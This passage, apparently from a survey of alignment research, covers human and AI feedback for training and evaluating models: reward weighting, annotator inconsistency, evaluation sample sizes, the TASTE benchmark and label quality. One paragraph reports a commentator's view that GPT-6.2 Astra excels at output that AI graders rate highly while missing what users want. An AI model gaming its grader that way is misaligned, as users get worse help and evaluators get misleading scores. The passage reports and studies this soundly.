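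*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) makes such weights explicit by turning Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into separately scored criteria. AI feedback sets the initial weights, which remain adjustable. People could then review a list of weights instead of thousands of comparisons. AI feedback can suggest reasonable weights, but someone has to be accountable for choosing between candour and caution on other people's behalf.

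Inferring the weights from people's comparisons is harder. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) notes that different annotators may prefer different trade-offs, which makes their combined labels inconsistent. This can happen even if each annotator's own labels are consistent.

Training can also fail when everyone agrees. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) discusses an earlier result that when rewards are weighted sums of features, the best-fitting reward can rank response B above response A even though everyone prefers A. Training minimizes the total error over all pairs, so getting a unanimous pair wrong may allow a better fit on other pairs. Developers can check for this by testing the reward separately on pairs where everyone agrees.

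### Checking that training worked

Without labels, a failure can go unnoticed because the training signal may look normal throughout. In earlier examples, entropy kept falling after accuracy had peaked, and coherent labels tracked political leaning instead of truth.

Canavan and colleagues also created this problem in mathematics. They took pairs of solutions, one right and one wrong, and added a character to the prompt who agreed with one of them at random. They tried unusual punctuation and changes of tense as well. The most noticeable features made the methods less accurate. They could measure this loss of accuracy only because they had the correct answers, and they point out that those wouldn't be available for real tasks beyond human ability.

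Real data can also be lopsided. Someone who wants to detect malicious code may have thousands of safe examples and almost no malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues tested this with training sets in which 50%, 99% or all of the command sequences were safe. None of their methods reliably handled either misleading features or lopsided data.

Checking a model can take far fewer labels than training it. With about 400 randomly chosen examples, a developer can estimate a model's accuracy to within roughly five percentage points. Ruling out rare failures takes more labels. Finding no harmful responses among 300 gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are harmful, but lowering that limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 responses. These figures assume that the labels are correct and that the examples resemble those the model will meet in use.

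An objective test can sometimes replace human checkers. In August 2026, Anthropic described AI agents that try to fix one alignment failure at a time in another model. Each agent proposes a method, trains the model for about 30 minutes, and tests the fix on safety benchmarks. Anthropic cautions that such evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment, so people still need to check that a better score means better behaviour.

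AI graders may also miss things that users notice. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly but poor at working out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz also reports that user feedback was mostly negative. This is one commentator's impression, but users' reactions are evidence that an AI grader can't supply.

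### Judging research proposals

For some work there is no objective test, and expert judgment is the best available standard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their scores in pairs, and revised them. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

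The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and no other model did clearly better than that. Fable 5 scored 48% at a low effort setting, so more reasoning evidently helped.

The benchmark's design favors people. A researcher's preference defines the right answer, so a model that noticed a flaw every researcher had missed would lose marks. It also uses pairs on which a person felt sure. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed only 53% of the time.

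Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions to find out why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 23% of disagreements came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalize. Better models could overtake people on all of these. But 21% arose because researchers gave different weights to a proposal's importance, tractability and novelty, or combined them differently. A more capable model could predict those weights, but it couldn't prove that one researcher's were correct.

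### When the human labels are worse

Human labels can also be less accurate than the model's own. Wen and colleagues' label-free method did better than people on a blog-post test. Human annotators labelled 48 training examples with 53.8% accuracy, barely better than guessing, and using those labels as examples in the prompt failed to bring out the model's ability at the task.

Some human preference data is worse than none. Banerjee and colleagues tested SHP, a dataset that infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments. All three models trained on it scored lower on helpfulness than they had before that training. Reddit scores depend on humour and visibility as well as helpfulness, and forum comments are poor examples of how an assistant should respond.

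In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some labels don't express a preference. They found that one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and zero to a reworded version.

Those are extreme cases. When annotators rated pairs of prompts with the same meaning, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. But the errors may not cancel out, because the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

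This challenges the description of human feedback as low-bias, although the rating scale may explain part of the pattern. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict annotators could look more reliable than they are. Removing the less strict annotators could also exclude people who sincerely hold a more permissive view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators would produce better reward models.

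They suggest repeating a small number of questions to find out which answers are stable. But repetition won't reveal that annotators understand the question differently. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean supportive, each will answer consistently and they will keep disagreeing. More labels wouldn't resolve that disagreement, but a clearer instruction might.
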